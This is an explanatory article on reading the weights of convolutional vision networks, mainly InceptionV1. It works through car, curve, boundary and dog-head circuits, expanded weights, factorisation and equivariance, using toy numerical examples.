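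To measure how much a kernel depends on position at all, one can split it into its average and the remainder:

$$K_c(i,j) = m_c + D_c(i,j), \qquad \sum_{i,j} D_c(i,j) = 0$$

The average m_c multiplies the total activation under the kernel, wherever the part is, and D_c contains everything that depends on the part's position. In the constructed unit, both averages are 1/9, which is small compared with weights of 2, so the unit's response depends almost entirely on arrangement. A kernel with the same weight everywhere has D_c = 0 and responds only to the part's presence. Trained kernels can fall anywhere between these extremes, and a brighter bottom row in a picture of the weights does not by itself show whether m_c or D_c is larger.

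### The car unit in mixed4c

The most discussed car unit in InceptionV1 is mixed4c 447. A diagram by Olah and colleagues shows mixed4b units 237, 373 and 491, from the previous module, feeding into it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah describes the strongest inputs as detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The kernels give more weight to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights for the car body are positive almost everywhere, but larger in the lower part. Olah calls the result a very simple, crude recipe for a car, which he and his colleagues read directly off the weights.

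In the split above, the body kernel seems to have a large average and a modest remainder, so it provides evidence that a car is nearby but only a little about how the car is placed. The window and wheel kernels provide most of the information about vertical layout. This is plausible because painted metal covers most of a car, so a detector for it would be active over many neighbouring cells.

Unit 447 is at the end of the 5×5 branch if the module's branches are counted in their usual order: 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling. Each of its kernels then has 25 weights, with the top and bottom rows 64 pixels apart in the image. On a saloon car 4.5 metres long, the middle of the side windows is roughly 0.8 metres above the centre of the wheels. That gap spans about 40 pixels, or two and a half rows of the kernel, if the car fills the width of the photograph, and little more than one row if it fills half the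 width.

The wheels are farther apart, at about 2.7 metres. On the car that fills the photograph, they are more than eight columns apart, so a 5×5 kernel cannot cover both. On the smaller car, they are about four columns apart and just fit. The constructed unit, with a weight of 2 at each bottom corner, is therefore too simple a model of the real one. A unit that detects cars of many sizes has to respond to one or two wheels across a range of columns, and a broad band of positive weights along the bottom would do this better than two isolated peaks.

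How much the published reading establishes depends on how accurately its inputs are labelled. Answering an audience question about this in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that feature visualisations are only suggestive variable names, while the weights are the actual code. The weights define a car detector in terms of window, wheel and body detectors. Anyone who doubts those labels has to go back a layer and examine how those detectors are defined, and with enough work can trace the definitions back to the pixels.

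The reading also covers only a small share of the weights. Mixed4b has 512 units, so a unit with 5×5 kernels has 12,800 weights from that module once the bottleneck has been multiplied out, and the three kernels contain only 75 of them. *Visualizing Weights* describes the usual practice as choosing the inputs with the largest weights, and notes that this leaves out a long tail of small ones. Nobody knows how much of the computation is in that tail. A hundred equally active inputs with weights of 0.05 together contribute as much as one with a weight of 5. Choosing inputs by weight size can also miss a channel with small weights and large activations, because of the scaling ambiguity described above.

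The windows-above-wheels pattern is real despite these gaps, since its weights affect the unit's total whenever the window and wheel detectors fire. The unit's other weights may add to the same preference, partly undo it or leave it unchanged. Testing this requires an experiment on the whole unit, such as turning the kernels upside down and measuring the effect.

### Displaying the weights

The most direct display is one grid of weights for each input channel. Colour shows the sign of each weight and colour intensity shows its size, while a feature visualisation of the input channel beside each grid labels it. *Visualizing Weights* calls a set of these grids a "small multiple", after the term for repeated charts with the same axes. If several related units take input from several related channels, the grids can form a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. The reader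 sees every sign and offset, but has to combine the grids mentally to see what a given position favours overall.

Another display turns the calculation round and prints one picture for each kernel position. At offset (i, j), the weights from all the input channels form a list of numbers, and gradient ascent finds an image that maximises the corresponding weighted sum of activations:

$$f_{ij} = \sum_c K_c(i,j)\,h_c$$

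For a 5×5 kernel, the result is a grid of 25 small images. When the Circuits team applied this method to a car unit, the images showed window features above wheel features. Someone who has never seen a kernel can recognise this layout immediately. The display also includes all input channels, while a page of separate grids usually has room for only a few.

However, *Visualizing Weights* warns that an optimised image cannot capture a position that responds to several very different things. If the weights at the bottom left favour both wheels and dogs' paws, the image may show only one of them or an uninformative blend, whereas two separate grids would show both.

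Negative weights are also nearly invisible in this display. In the constructed unit, the weights at top centre are 2 for windows and −1 for wheels, so an image that maximises the sum contains a window and no wheel. If the wheel weight were 0, the image would still contain a window and probably no wheel. At bottom centre, the weights are −1 for windows and 0 for wheels, so no image can raise the sum above zero. The search would end at some picture without windows, which might suggest a preference that the unit does not have. Because the search runs separately for each position, a position with tiny weights can produce as vivid a picture as one with large weights, unless the display fades or shrinks the weak ones.

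The picture grid also has the general weaknesses of optimised images, including the influence of a learned prior. It is useful for finding a possible layout, but the separate kernels are better for checking it, because only they show whether the top row of the wheel kernel is negative, zero or just slightly less positive than the bottom row.

*Visualizing Weights* also describes a quick check that requires no knowledge of the inputs. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a method for summarising a large table by a few additive components, reduces all the input channels to three groups, shown in red, green and blue. For ten units in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, this produced orderly spatial patterns. These patterns show that the weights vary systematically with position, but they cannot identify the parts.

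In networks that average over all positions at the end, as InceptionV1 does, the kernels of the last few layers consist almost entirely of horizontal bands. The article shows this for eight units in the 5×5 branch of mixed5b. Windows above wheels is also a horizontal pattern, so a banded kernel in those layers would be weak evidence of a layout specific to cars. The car unit is in an earlier layer, mixed4c, but comparing its kernels with those of unrelated units in the same branch is still worthwhile, because a pattern they all share probably has more to do with the architecture than with cars.

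### Curves assembled from earlier curves

Curve detectors are a second case, in which both the parts and the whole are curves. Those in mixed3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The diagrams by Olah and colleagues include four units from mixed3a (71, 81, 145 and 147) and four from mixed3b (330, 342, 379 and 385). The team tested unit 379 thoroughly with drawings and photographs, so its label as a curve detector is about as well supported as any such label.

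When an early detector and a later one have the same preferred orientation, the strong positive weights in the 5×5 kernel form a curve in that orientation, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a test for a "tangent curve" at each point along the larger curve. A short piece of curve raises the later unit's total if it lies on the larger curve, and has little effect or slightly lowers the total if it lies beside it. The positive weights are therefore arranged in the shape that the unit detects, much as the weights for windows and wheels are arranged like the parts of a car.

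Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the same path. A slightly rotated early detector often has stronger positive weights at the end of the path that it fits better. This graded pattern is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a single bright row would be, because it relates a detector's orientation to the position of its largest weights, and researchers can establish each of these separately.

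Olah and colleagues give the preferred radius of these units as around 60 pixels. A kernel step in mixed3b is 8 pixels, so the outer columns of a 5×5 kernel are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, an arc with a 60-pixel radius departs from a straight line by only about 2 pixels, a quarter of a step, but its direction turns by about 30 degrees. Positions alone would hardly distinguish the arc from a straight line. Most of the information about the bend must come from which early detectors fire at each end, and from those detectors' own response to curvature.

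The car example is similar. A kernel that favours wheels at the bottom left contains little information about the shape of the wheels, because the wheel detector has already captured it. In both cases, the kernel adds a coarse arrangement to finer detail from earlier layers, so a reader who looks at one kernel in isolation sees only the coarse arrangement.

The curve kernels are simple enough to write by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that hand-written curve units respond to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. No comparable reconstruction supports the reading of the car unit. Its inputs are more abstract, and rebuilding it would first require building window, wheel and body detectors.

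### What a negative weight might be for

People rarely disagree much about what a positive weight in a plausible place means. Negative weights are harder to interpret because the same value can have at least three roles.

The most obvious role of negative weights is to penalise a part in the wrong place, as the −1 weights in the constructed unit do. Training could produce such weights even though few photographs show cars on their roofs, because a convolutional layer evaluates the unit at every position, including positions between cars. In a photograph of a car park, one car may appear above another. At the position between them, the upper car's wheels are above the centre and the lower car's windows are below it, as in an upside-down car. Car-body detectors would be active on both sides and would raise the unit's total. Negative weights for wheels above and windows below could keep the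 unit from firing there while still letting it fire for each car. If this is their main use, they help locate upright cars, and reject inverted ones only as a by-product.

A negative weight may instead reflect competition between objects. The weights from a dog-snout detector to a car unit could be negative at every offset, because a snout anywhere nearby makes a car less likely. Such weights don't reflect the layout of a car. Olah and colleagues describe similar competition between the pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other at each step, sharpening the contrast. They credit Gabriel Goh, a member of the team, with identifying the use of negative weights for specialisation, the first recurring pattern they found in circuits.

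The third possibility is a correction for evidence that two inputs share. Imagine an input A that responds to car windows but also to any shiny surface, and an input B that responds only to shiny surfaces. Write w for the strength of the window and s for the strength of the shine:

$$A = w + s, \qquad B = s, \qquad A - B = w$$

A car unit with a weight of 1 for A and −1 for B at the same offset responds only to the window. For a car with a shiny roof, w and s are both 1, so the two inputs contribute 2 − 1 = 1. For a kettle, w is 0 and s is 1, so they contribute 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who saw only the kernel for B would wrongly conclude that shiny surfaces count against cars, which are usually shiny. The weight for B makes sense only alongside the weight for A. The formula for log-odds cannot produce this case because it assumes the inputs are independent.

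The shape of the kernel gives some indication of which role a negative weight most likely plays. A penalty for misplaced parts should come with positive weights for the same part elsewhere in the kernel. Weights for a competing object are more likely to be negative throughout the kernel, or wherever the object's parts would overlap with the car. A correction should appear at the same offsets as the positive weights of another channel that often fires at the same time. These signs are not conclusive, and a single weight can serve more than one purpose.

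Attribution on photographs can narrow it down further. A researcher can sort image patches by how much inhibition the negative weights contribute. If the most inhibited patches lie between or just below cars, the weights probably help with location. If they show dogs, competition is more likely. If they show ordinary cars that activate the unit anyway, because another input outweighs the inhibition, the weights look like a correction. The inhibition may also rarely be large enough to matter, in which case the negative region belongs in the printed kernel but explains little about how the unit responds to photographs.

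In the curve detectors, negative weights seem to serve two of these roles at once, rejecting the opposite curve and cancelling the response to straight lines. A curve and its opposite run parallel at their midpoints, so a straight line through that point partly resembles both. If early detectors for the two orientations respond equally to the line, a positive weight for one and an equal negative weight for the other cancel its effect. This would fit the team's observation that curve detectors do not fire strongly for straight lines, but the cancellation depends on how strongly each early detector responds to a line, which cannot be determined from the kernel alone.

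## Tracing weights across bottlenecks and several layers

In InceptionV1, the car unit's 5×5 kernels take their input from the 24 channels of a bottleneck, and each channel mixes all 512 units of mixed4b, so the network stores no kernel directly from a wheel detector to the car unit. Because so few channels carry information from so many units, each channel often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its 5×5 kernel hard to interpret. Researchers get the window and wheel kernels they interpret by multiplying the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it.

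The bottleneck reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 16. Connecting 512 channels directly to the 64 units of the 5×5 branch would take 5 × 5 × 512 × 64 = 819,200 weights, while connecting them through 24 channels takes 512 × 24 + 5 × 5 × 24 × 64 = 50,688.

### Multiplying through the bottleneck

Let P_rc be the weight from input channel c to bottleneck channel r, and let S_r(i, j) be the car unit's weight for bottleneck channel r at offset (i, j). If we ignore the ReLU between the two steps, the kernel from channel c to the car unit is

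$$K_c(i,j) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} S_r(i,j)\,P_{rc}$$

where R is the width of the bottleneck. Suppose that R is 2, that the first bottleneck channel adds the wheel and window activations, and that the second subtracts the window activation from the wheel activation.

| Offset | Weight for channel 1 (wheel + window) | Weight for channel 2 (wheel − window) | Product for wheels | Product for windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
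| Above the centre | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Below the centre | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The stored weights in the second and third columns do not look like a car, but the products clearly favour windows above wheels.

The bottleneck also limits which kernels are possible. The products for the 5×5 branch of mixed4c can be arranged in a table with a row for each of the 512 input channels and a column for each combination of offset and unit, which makes 1,600 columns. This table is the product of a 512×24 table and a 24×1,600 table, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 24. For a single unit the limit hardly matters, because the 25 offsets already cap the rank at 25. For the whole branch, though, the rank could reach 512 without the bottleneck. With it, there is a set of 24 input channels whose kernels determine those of the other 488. Each of the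 other kernels is a weighted sum of those 24, with the same weights for all 64 units.

For example, suppose a dog's paw enters both channels of the small bottleneck above with a weight of 0.5. Its products are then 0 above the centre and 1 below, half those of the wheel. Every unit that takes input from these two channels therefore has paw weights half as large as its wheel weights. The car unit's positive weight for paws would be a by-product of the bottleneck and wouldn't mean that paws indicate cars.

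Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the kernels in their diagrams are products of this kind and ignore one ReLU. That ReLU matters in the small example. A window on its own gives channel 1 an activation of 1 and channel 2 a total of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The window therefore contributes 1 whether it is above or below the centre. The product gives 2 above and 0 below, which wrongly makes the position of a lone window seem to matter.

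If channel 2 has a bias of 1, its activation falls from 1 to 0 when the window appears, and the car unit's total changes by 2 above the centre and 0 below, as the product predicts. The product is exact as long as no bottleneck channel falls below zero before the ReLU. For the real car unit, a researcher could record which of the 24 channels are active in photographs of cars and recompute the wheel and window kernels from those channels alone. If windows still came out above wheels, leaving the ReLU out of the product would be less of a concern.

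### Using gradients to multiply weights

*Visualizing Weights* calls these products *expanded weights*, and applies the idea to layers that are further apart too. For two successive convolutions that move one cell at a time, the expanded weight adds up every route through the layer in between:

$$K_c(i,j) = \sum_m \sum_{(p,q)} V_m(p,q)\,U_{mc}(i-p,\;j-q)$$

Here U_mc is the kernel from input channel c to intermediate unit m, and V_m is the kernel from m to the final unit. The expanded kernel is larger than either original. For example, a 3×3 kernel applied after a 5×5 kernel gives a 7×7 one.

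Writing out this sum for an Inception module would be laborious, since each module has four branches and some steps between modules involve pooling. The Circuits team instead let the software's gradient calculation do the work. They removed each non-linear operation or replaced it with the closest linear one. Once everything between two layers is linear, the gradient of the final unit's value z is the expanded weight itself:

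$$\frac{\partial z(x,y)}{\partial h_c(x+i,\;y+j)} = K_c(i,j)$$

This gradient is the same for every image, and one backward pass from a single position gives the kernels for all input channels. A researcher doesn't need to know which variables hold the weights, which helps with an unfamiliar model. But the gradient doesn't include the biases, so expanded weights don't show how much evidence an intermediate unit needs before it fires.

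*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits series, says that removing the non-linear steps does not approximate the model's behaviour very well. It argues that the result is still a rough guide to what would have happened if the intermediate units had fired.

Expanded weights across several layers often form smooth patterns of positive and negative regions. *Visualizing Weights* describes this smoothness as typical and compares the patterns to electron orbitals, using the weights between conv2d1 and mixed3b 268 as its example. It presents them as a hint of rich spatial structure over several layers but doesn't claim to explain them. Some smoothness should come from the arithmetic alone, because neighbouring expanded weights are sums over largely overlapping sets of routes. A smooth expanded pattern is therefore weaker evidence of a learned layout than an equally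 smooth kernel between adjacent layers.

### Colour at the centre: mixed3b 208

Unit 208 of mixed3b responds to black-and-white areas at its centre. Its strongest inputs from mixed3a are units that distinguish black and white from colour, but explaining the unit this way is a little circular, because it accounts for one black-and-white detector in terms of several others. Tracing the weights back one more layer, to conv2d2, gives a simpler explanation. *Visualizing Weights* displays the 18 largest expanded weights, which together amount to a test for the absence of colour at the centre.

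Multiplying the weights works well here because of their signs. Black-and-white detectors have mostly negative weights for colours, and unit 208 has positive weights for black-and-white detectors at its centre. Each route through these detectors therefore gives colour at the centre a negative weight, and the routes reinforce one another when added.

The size of an expanded weight is less reliable than its sign. Let k be the strength of the colour, and suppose a black-and-white detector computes ReLU(1 − k) and the later unit gives it a weight of 2. The expanded weight for colour is then −2, which is correct until k reaches 1. At k = 3, the expanded weight correctly gives a drop, but of 6 instead of 2, because the detector's output cannot go below zero.

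### Texture on either side: mixed3b 345

Expanded weights fail more badly for boundary detectors, which get much of their input from *high-low frequency detectors*. These respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth or blurred area on the other. The Circuits team had not expected such a feature to exist, but found 15 of them in mixed3a. In photographs, they often fire where a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's feathered head, meets an out-of-focus background. They also fire at texture changes that are not object boundaries, such as the text of a watermark.

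To test this description, the team made images with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line, and varied the line's angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle. The angle includes which side has the detail, so separate detectors respond to detail on the left and on the right.

Unit 345 of mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, takes input from both kinds of high-low frequency detector. Its positive weights for them run down a vertical line, regardless of which side has the detail. This makes sense because a sharp object can be on either side of the edge. The unit also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Boundary detection seems to be the main use of high-low frequency detectors in the network. Eight of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections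 to them detect boundaries of some sort.

Yet the expanded weights from conv2d2 89, which responds to fine texture, to unit 345 almost vanish. A few numbers show why. Let *left* and *right* be the amount of fine texture on each side, and let

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{left} - \text{right}), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{right} - \text{left}), \qquad C = A + B$$

Here A and B are high-low frequency detectors and C is the boundary detector. Without the ReLUs, the weight from left to C is 1 through A and −1 through B, which adds up to 0. The same is true for right.

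| Left | Right | A | B | C | C predicted from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other pair of weights would solve the problem. Both weights would have to be 1 to give 3 in each of the first two rows, but the third row would then be 6 instead of 0. The boundary detector computes the size of the difference between the two sides, which a weighted sum of them can't do.

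An expanded weight near zero can therefore mean that the earlier unit has no influence or that it has strong influences in opposite directions. Imperfect cancellation can be even more misleading. If C were A + 0.8B, the expanded weights would be 0.2 for left and −0.2 for right, which would suggest a weak detector of texture on the left. But texture on the right alone would still give 2.4, compared with 3 for texture on the left.

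### Keeping opposite cases apart

*Visualizing Weights* suggests three ways to handle such cases but leaves the details for later work. The toy boundary detector is small enough for trying all three.

One option is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce. For the left side, this is 1, when A is active and B is not. It makes sense to compute the smallest gradient too, which is −1 here, because the two values together show a strong effect in both directions where the expanded weight showed none. In a deep network, finding these values requires a search over images. Adding up only the positive routes gives an upper limit on the largest gradient without a search, but the limit may be too high, since there may be no image that activates all the necessary units at once.

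Another method is to take the gradient on a particular image with the ReLUs left in. A network built from convolutions and ReLUs is linear for small enough changes to the image, except exactly at the points where a ReLU switches, so the gradient describes those changes accurately. The gradient is (1, −1) when the texture is on the left and (−1, 1) when it is on the right. But the gradient on any one image covers only one of these cases, and routes through inactive units contribute nothing to it.

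The last suggestion is to compute the gradient on many images and factor the results into a few recurring cases. Averaging the gradients would obscure these cases. If 60% of the images have the texture on the left, with gradient (1, −1), and 40% have it on the right, with gradient (−1, 1), the average is (0.2, −0.2), which resembles the misleading weak detector above. A method that allows negative coefficients also merges the two cases, because one gradient is −1 times the other. Putting positive and negative parts in separate columns avoids this. With columns for left positive, left negative, right positive and right negative, the two gradients become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Neither is a positive multiple of the other, so a factorisation with non-negative coefficients can separate them.

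Including the intermediate layer is often simpler than skipping it. The kernels from conv2d2 to the high-low frequency detectors are easy to interpret, as are the kernels from those detectors to unit 345. The cancellation appears only in the product of the two.

### Summarising many kernels with a few patterns

The high-low frequency detectors themselves have a large number of input kernels. Conv2d2 has 192 channels, so six detectors with 3×3 kernels have 10,368 expanded weights from it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reduces them to two groups of inputs with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights as

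$$K_{uc}(i,j) \approx \sum_{f=1}^{F} a_{cf}\,s_{uf}(i,j), \qquad a_{cf} \ge 0$$

Each factor f has a membership coefficient a for each input channel and a small grid s for each detector u, which gives the positions. The memberships cannot be negative, but the grid values can be positive or negative, hence the name *one-sided* factorisation. With two factors, the six detectors need 2 × 192 memberships and 2 × 6 × 9 grid values, or 492 numbers.

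One factor turned out to group conv2d2 units that respond to fine textures, and the other grouped units that respond to coarse or smooth ones. The grids for the two factors are almost mirror images in sign. An idealised detector for fine texture on the left would have

$$s_{\text{fine}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad s_{\text{smooth}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

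If each factor has an activation of 1 where its texture is present, fine texture down the left column and smooth texture down the right contribute 4 each, for a total of 8. Swapping the textures gives −8, and fine texture everywhere gives 0. The real kernels have a similar 1-2-1 pattern down each column.

All the detectors draw on the same two groups of inputs, so their orientation must come from the arrangement of the weights. The team confirmed this by showing the two factors images with a single frequency, and found that the factors' responses depended on frequency but hardly at all on the angle of the pattern. Even conv2d2 181, which already responds to a contrast between textures, seems to feed into mixed3a 70 as another source of fine texture. If mixed3a 70 used the arrangement that unit 181 detects, its kernel should have a positive stripe down the middle, and it doesn't. The detectors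 are an especially clear example of a single layer of weights creating a layout from parts that have none.

The bottleneck could make the result look neater than it is, since it forces the weights into a product of channel lists and spatial grids. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this possibility and answers it by finding similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, some of which have no bottleneck at that point.

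*Visualizing Weights* reports that a few factors often account for much of the variance in a unit's weights, but it also describes drawbacks. A factor can mix unrelated things. In a boundary detector, for example, the basic method puts detectors for texture on the left and texture on the right into one factor, since both have positive weights at the same positions. A factor is also a blend of units, each with its own ReLU, so no single threshold determines when the factor is active. And if every unit gets its own set of factors, the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole network, so researchers who want one have to convert the factors back into units.

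For the car unit, factoring could group several wheel detectors under a single grid, which would be much easier to read than a page of similar kernels. Someone would still have to check that the group contained only wheel detectors.

### Choosing which connections to examine

An input's weight times its typical activation is a better guide to how much it matters than its weight alone, because the scale of each input channel is arbitrary. An input with a weight of 0.2 and a typical activation of 50 contributes 10, while one with a weight of 2 and a typical activation of 1 contributes 2.

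A unit's typical activation depends on the images. Suppose a wheel unit has an activation of 50 at 1% of positions and is otherwise silent, while a texture unit has an activation of 1 everywhere. The wheel unit's average is 0.5 and the texture unit's is 1, so with equal weights the texture unit ranks higher, even though the wheel unit contributes 50 times as much where it fires. Averaging only over positions where the car unit fires would correct this.

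With that correction, however, the average misses inhibition. A negative weight for wheels above the centre works by keeping the car unit off, and the average excludes positions where the unit is off. A study of part layout therefore needs a second list, drawn from positions where the positive contributions and the bias would have activated the unit without the negative contributions.

Any such ranking still leaves a long tail of small weights unexplained. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights even in curve detectors, where the main pattern is very clear. They saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves makes these detectors fire. But *Visualizing Weights* suggests that, in general, the tail could be doing something important and subtle.

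Some of the weights in the tail, and some of the large ones, may do nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Having fewer dimensions than features produced *interference weights*, connections between features that did not help the network or made it slightly worse, like the paw kernel in the example above. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary.

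Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained network. Multiplying out the weights of a one-layer language model turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between readable units. Among the connections from the text fragment "IN" to possible next fragments, the largest made "utions" more likely, though "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. They therefore ranked connections by their effect on the model's output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (units of prediction error), compared with a training loss of about 3.33. Ranking by weight size did far worse at every level of removal.

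Many connections still remained. In a random sample, 47.6% helped the model at least slightly on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. If 2.4% were also enough for the car unit's 12,800 expanded weights from mixed4b, that would be about 310 weights, or a dozen full kernels, compared with the three in the published account. A convolutional network might be quite different, but a dozen kernels would fit on one page and could be checked by eye.

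## Reading circuits for different poses, orientations and image positions

A kernel can encode only one arrangement of a part and a whole. That is enough for upright cars, whose windows are above their wheels, but not for dog heads in profile, where the snout can be to the left or right of the eyes.

A head unit could have positive weights for a snout on both sides. Suppose it has a weight for each side and a bias b, and gives 1 for a snout on either side:

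$$w_{\text{left}} + b = 1, \qquad w_{\text{right}} + b = 1$$

With snouts on both sides, the total is 2 − b. The bias b can't be positive, or the unit would fire without any snout. An impossible head with two snouts therefore produces a total of at least 2, twice that of a real head.

A unit whose positive weights are widened to cover every pose becomes a jumble detector. Like the toy car unit with equal weights everywhere, it ignores how the parts are arranged. It would respond about as strongly to a picture of a dog's head cut into pieces and shuffled as to the original, provided the part detectors still recognised the pieces.

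### Separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 has a more elaborate solution. It has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its units respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit of such units across four layers. For three layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. The circuit ends in units that take positive input from both sets and respond to heads in either pose. They call this pattern "unioning over cases", and were somewhat surprised that training could produce it when a jumble detector would have been much simpler.

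The two pathways inhibit each other at every step. In a toy version, built like the toy boundary detector, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position, and let

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l), \qquad U = L + R$$

| Input | l | r | L | R | U | U without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
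| Head facing left, with some evidence for the other pose | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Snouts on both sides | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Inhibition removes the extra response to a head with two snouts. The final unit responds to either pose but not to both at once, so Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation XOR. The circuit still works on a photograph of two dogs facing each other, because the pathways can be active at different positions in the image.

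The toy version exaggerates the effect. A dog looking straight at the camera might provide equal evidence for both poses, and if the two signals cancelled completely, the final unit would not activate. The trained network must either inhibit less strongly or detect frontal faces in another way.

The pathways include units that respond to a head together with a neck. A dog's head is to the left of its neck when it faces left and to the right when it faces right. Each head-with-neck unit has positive weights for a head only on the side that matches the direction it detects. A unit that responded to the parts in any arrangement would have positive weights on both sides.

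### Joining the two pathways

The final units also have different kernels for the two poses. Their positive weights extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at the same point.

In one dimension, suppose that each head detector is most active at the middle of the head, one cell away from the snout. A left-facing dog's snout is then one cell to the left of that peak. For the final unit to be most active at the snout, its largest weight for left-facing heads must be one cell to the right of its centre. The rows of weights (0, 1, 2) for left-facing heads and (2, 1, 0) for right-facing heads would do this. If both rows were (1, 1, 1), the unit would be equally active at three neighbouring positions, and a later layer could not locate the snout from its output.

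In a footnote, Olah and colleagues report more direct routes by which parts of heads influence the later head detectors without going through either pathway. They don't say how strong these routes are, and the answer matters for the interpretation. Let p be the total activation of the eye, fur and snout detectors, wherever the parts are, and let β be the strength of the direct route:

$$U = L + R + \beta p$$

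With β = 0.1, an intact head (L = 3, p = 3) gives a final activation of 3.3 and a shuffled head (L = R = 0, p = 3) gives 0.3, so the final unit depends heavily on arrangement. With β = 2, the activations are 9 and 6, and the unit is mostly a jumble detector, even though the kernels in the two pathways are unchanged. Attribution on photographs could measure how much of the final activation comes through each pathway. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the circuit in a later article by editing its weights.

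Pooling can also make a network respond similarly to left and right views of an object. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, tested AlexNet on computer-rendered objects seen from nine angles, from one profile to the other. They scored each layer highly if its responses differed between angles but were alike for mirrored views. For faces, chairs and animals, the score was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onwards. Replacing that layer with a plain average over positions produced similar scores, so the layer's learned weights were not responsible.

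Their explanation is that mirroring an image ends up mirroring each activation map in the last convolutional layer, and a map has the same average as its mirror image. But this works only for channels that respond to both views. If a channel responds only to left-facing heads, mirroring the photograph moves the activation to a different channel, so the first channel's average changes. Units like those at the end of the dog-head circuit therefore have to combine the two views before pooling discards position. Farzmahdi and colleagues found that this mirror symmetry increased with depth, as it would if successive layers combined more and more cases.

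Cars scored highly from the first convolutional layer. A car's front and back are similar enough that a side view looks much like its own mirror image, so a car unit may not need separate pathways for cars facing left and right. This fits the published reading of mixed4c 447, where the layout is mainly vertical.

The effect also appeared in other convolutional networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but not in a vision transformer.

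### Copies of a feature and copies of its weights

The two dog-head pathways are an example of *equivariance*, which means that transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the activations. In symbols, a function f is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation g in some set, such as rotations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, collected examples from InceptionV1. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are spaced around the full circle, so rotating a curve by about 36 degrees moves the activation from one detector to the next. In the formula, g rotates the image on the left-hand side and reorders the ten detectors on the right-hand side.

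If both the inputs and the outputs of a layer come in transformed copies, the weights between them can have a matching symmetry:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Here a and b are units at particular positions, and T transforms both the unit and its position. For mirroring, write a′ for the mirrored partner of a. Its kernel is then the mirrored kernel:

$$K_{a' \to b'}(-i,\, j) = K_{a \to b}(i,\, j)$$

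Some units are their own partners because they respond equally to both views. The formula therefore has different consequences for different connections:

| Input | Output | What the symmetry requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored pair | Mirrored pair | Four kernels, of which two determine the other two | Heads to head-with-neck units |
| Own partner | Mirrored pair | Mirrored kernels from the same input | Human detectors to units for a human beside an animal |
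| Mirrored pair | Own partner | Mirrored kernels from the two inputs | Left-facing and right-facing heads to a head in either pose |
| Own partner | Own partner | A kernel with left-right symmetry | Possibly wheels to a car unit |

The third row describes the joining step of the dog-head circuit, where the positive weights have to extend in opposite directions if the final unit treats both poses alike. The last row gives a prediction about cars. If the wheel detector and the car unit both respond equally to mirrored views, the kernel between them should be left-right symmetric. An asymmetric kernel would mean that at least one of the unit labels needs refining.

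The weights of the units for a human beside an animal encode the layout of whole objects. Weights from human detectors are positive on the side where the human belongs and negative on the other side. Weights from animal detectors, mainly dog detectors, have the opposite pattern. The mirrored unit has the same weights with left and right swapped.

Rotational symmetry can greatly reduce the number of kernels a reader has to study. Ten early curve detectors connect to ten late ones through 100 kernels. If the symmetry were exact, pairs of detectors with the same difference in orientation would have the same kernel, up to rotation, so ten kernels would determine all 100. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function repeated throughout a computer program, since a reader needs to understand the function only once.

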